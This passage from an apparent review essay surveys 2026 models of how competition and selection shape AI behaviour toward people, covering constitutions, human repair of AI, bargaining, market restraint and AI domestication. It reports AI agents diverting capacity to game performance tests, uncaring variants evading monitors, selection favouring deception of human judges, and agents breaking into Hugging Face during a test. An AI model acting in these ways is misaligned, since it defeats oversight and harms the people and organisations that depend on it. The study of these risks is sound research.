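The strict rule in the third row protected sharing but prevented so many trades that people received hardly more beer than under the second. The pragmatic farmers in the last row did better, although in this version they still gave 30% when their partner made no promise to share. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. Under the first three, people received about 6% of the beer in the final rounds.

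Random replacement of principles contributed to the decline alongside competition. In each round, every farm had a one-in-four chance of having one of ten possible principles, chosen at random, replaced with a newly written one. At that rate, a given principle has only about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds, even if selfish farms grow no faster than generous ones. In the Price equation, this loss belongs to transmission rather than selection. Chassang chose high rates of change and replacement to make the simulations cheaper. Because the same rates applied to every constitution, the comparison between constitutions is more reliable than the speed of the decline.

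Enforcement also requires constitutions that partners can see and that govern behaviour. Anthropic has published a constitution for its AI model, Claude, but Chassang notes that it would be hard to check that an agent applies its constitution to every important decision. A farmer who displayed a generous constitution but kept the beer would defeat all four versions. One giant farm that grew both crops would also defeat them, because it would not need to trade.

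### When AI stops needing people

In Lo and Zhao's model, people have a different kind of influence because they help to repair AI systems. A family of AI systems shares training and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit every copy at once. People then help to restore the copies, and try to favour those that have served them. Serving people slows a copy's growth in ordinary times but improves its chance of recovery after a failure. The AI families that grow fastest in the long run may therefore spend part of their time serving people.

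If people offer only repairs, selection favours this share of service:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by serving people. Accuracy, s, is the chance that people restore a copy that served them, and 1 − s is the chance that they restore one that didn't. The difference between these chances is r = 2s − 1. The AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it, is a. A negative result means no service. The table uses p = 2% and c = 10%.

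| Accuracy of human repairers | AI's own repair ability | Share of service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 20% |
| 95% | None | 15% |
| 95% | A tenth of people's | 4% |
| 100% | A quarter of people's | 0% |
| 85% | None | 0% |

Service to humans can disappear long before AI is as good as people at repairs. It can also disappear while AI still depends completely on people, if people can't tell which systems have served them.

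Rewards in ordinary times change the result. At 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal growth more than makes up for the growth it loses by serving people, and selection then favours AI that serves people all the time. This is close to the pro-market view that people who can recognise good service and pay for it will get it. But the gradual disempowerment argument gives reasons to doubt that people will always have the means to pay.

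Lo and Zhao describe several ways the arrangement could break down. AI systems might invest in repairing themselves once that took fewer resources than earning human help. A growing AI population could leave too little human help for each copy. People might also stop checking AI systems carefully, because whoever checks does all the work while most of the benefit goes to others.

Even if some service survives, it may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that service raises human population growth and that other AI activity lowers it. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories with identical starting conditions, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52% of the time. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still building up its capacity for repairs. If AI can't repair itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction in this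 model, because it would lose its repairers. These results depend on AI's assumed effect on human population, and Lo and Zhao don't say how AI would cause it.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the relationship as a bargain over resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only in exchange for something it needs or to avoid a damaging conflict. People can then stay better off than they were before AI only if:

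n < d + g

In this condition, n is the share of resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI, d is the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human help, and g is the fraction that people could destroy if bargaining failed. Suppose people need 5%. If the AI depends on them for 10% of its output, a deal that gives them this much is possible. If its dependence falls to 3%, people must also be able to destroy more than 2% of its output. Because g is a fraction of the AI's output, it shrinks as that output grows, unless people's power to do damage grows as well.

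Even if a deal that benefits people is possible, they may not get it. An AI with much more bargaining power than people pays them only enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than before AI. Mohseni also shows that groups who can replace one another undercut each other until none of them gains from the AI's dependence on them. By contrast, the owners of the only factory that makes an essential chip could prosper while everyone else did badly.

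When people have lost this leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them, and that caring must also survive selection. In Mohseni's model, an uncaring variant spreads if its expected punishment is smaller than the share of resources that caring variants give to people. If caring variants give 10%, monitors who catch a quarter of the uncaring variants and confiscate half of their resources can stop the spread, because they impose an average loss of 12.5%. If the monitors are drawn from the same AI population, and uncaring monitors catch nobody, the punishment becomes too weak once uncaring variants exceed 20% of the population.

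Mohseni assumes, without proving it from the model, that more capable AI will depend less on people. New kinds of human work could keep that dependence, d, above zero. An AI with limited wants might also leave people's land and energy alone, in which case people would keep what they had before. The pessimistic result is strongest for an AI that always has a use for more resources.

### What prices can restrain

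Markets might also influence AI agents without selecting among them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) keeps the agents' aims fixed and studies how prices change their behaviour. Each agent in his model controls a company's computing capacity and values both the company's profit and an unauthorised task, such as scoring well in performance tests without doing the work.

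If software companies' agents divert a lot of capacity to the tests, human engineers have less useful AI to work with, so companies want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to put some capacity back into real work.

Diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits many companies at once, such as a failure that spreads through shared computer systems. Such a loss would reduce profits but not the test scores. As the risk rises, honest work becomes less attractive and agents divert more. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

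Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for his equations, and their central estimates produced a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the estimates are guesses about the behaviour of systems like the models themselves. He also finds that moving a little spending from extra capacity to checking agents' work can make people better off.

This restraint works only if agents value profit to some degree, and it is only partial. When agents divert more capacity, output still falls, along with wages and owners' dividends. The restraint limits waste, which is a different problem from the loss of sharing in Chassang's model. Selection among companies would probably strengthen Pinter's restraint, because a company whose agent chases test scores earns less than its rivals. Selection would work against a company that gives beer to people who can't pay,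 because it also earns less.

### Whether AI is more like dogs or wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition will make AI selfish. They were replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems that pursue their own survival and power. They accept that AI systems vary, pass on their features and differ in success, which is all that selection requires. But they argue that selection tends to produce selfish animals in the wild, where no breeder decides which ones reproduce, whereas dog breeders have produced gentle animals by refusing to breed from those that bite.

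Boudry and Friederich judge whether AI is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 didn't come from GPT-4 competing in the wild. They don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people breed some dogs to fight, and armies may want AI that kills efficiently. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral" and copied itself without human supervision.

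*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), is less reassuring. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The three argue that breeding cattle for milk and sheep for wool made the animals no harder to control, but developers select AI for mental ability, the advantage that lets people control other animals. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objections at length.

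Müller and colleagues add that thousands of users can modify an openly available model, and that some of these breeders will prefer versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Imperfect controls also favour the systems that escape them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete", according to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research organisation.

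Boudry answers that thousands of independent farmers also bred dogs and crops, and that the varied tastes of the people selecting AI make it less likely that all AI will develop the same dangerous character. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. When developers find deceptive behaviour, they train the next version to avoid it.

The chess comparison is weak, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent may control a company's computers and bank account. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a version of Boudry's reply, appeared in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their abilities. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, according to Lo and Zhao.

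Chassang finds no evidence that agents made full copies of themselves, so people still controlled their reproduction in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But ideas and goals had begun to spread among the agents without people choosing them. The agents had set up a message board, where they shared attack methods and recruited others. One newcomer adopted an earlier agent's mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Other agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

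Even if humans had complete control over AI, the outcome would depend on what the breeders want. Boudry compares AI that maximises engagement to cigarettes designed to be addictive, and says the harm comes from human motives such as profit rather than from blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but his example shows that domestication can harm customers, since a developer that has to make money will breed AI that sells. The domestication objection is therefore a good reply to the prediction that AI will seek power for itself, but it gives little reason to expect that AI will be good for people.

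Even careful human selection can also reward the wrong trait by mistake. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If a system can raise its score by fooling the human judges as well as by being more capable, selection increases both deception and ability. Harris suggests relying on objective tests instead of human judgement, which should work better for computer code than for marriage advice. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem with punishment, where stronger penalties encourage real service only until evading them becomes the better strategy.

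### Which assumptions researchers could check

Researchers could already measure some of the quantities that decide these results, at least for today's AI agents.

| Model | What decides the result | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Ely and Szentes | Whether buyers can detect small faults | Plant slightly faulty agents among good ones and count how many auditors find |
| Chassang | Whether stated principles predict behaviour | Compare agents' published rules with records of their decisions |
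| Lo and Zhao | Who repairs AI, and whether people reward the right systems | Record who restores service after failures and which systems get help first |
| Mohseni | How much AI output needs people, and the cost of getting caught | Track the human work in chips, power and data centres, and the penalties for misconduct |
| Pinter | How much capacity agents divert | Check whether work that passes a test also does its job |
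| Boudry and Friederich | Who decides which AI systems get copied | Keep a register of deployed models and who authorised each copy |

These measurements would describe current systems, which could change quickly. An auditor who finds 90% of faulty agents this year may find far fewer once agents become better at hiding. Repeated measurements would therefore be more useful than a single result, particularly for tracking how fast AI's need for human repair and maintenance is falling.

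The growth gap between organisations that serve people and those that don't is hard to measure, because few organisations yet run with little human involvement. Partly automated companies could provide early evidence if researchers recorded how fast each one grows, what it gives up for the public, and what it gets back. For example, a delivery firm that avoids schools at closing time may win a city contract that makes up for the lost business.
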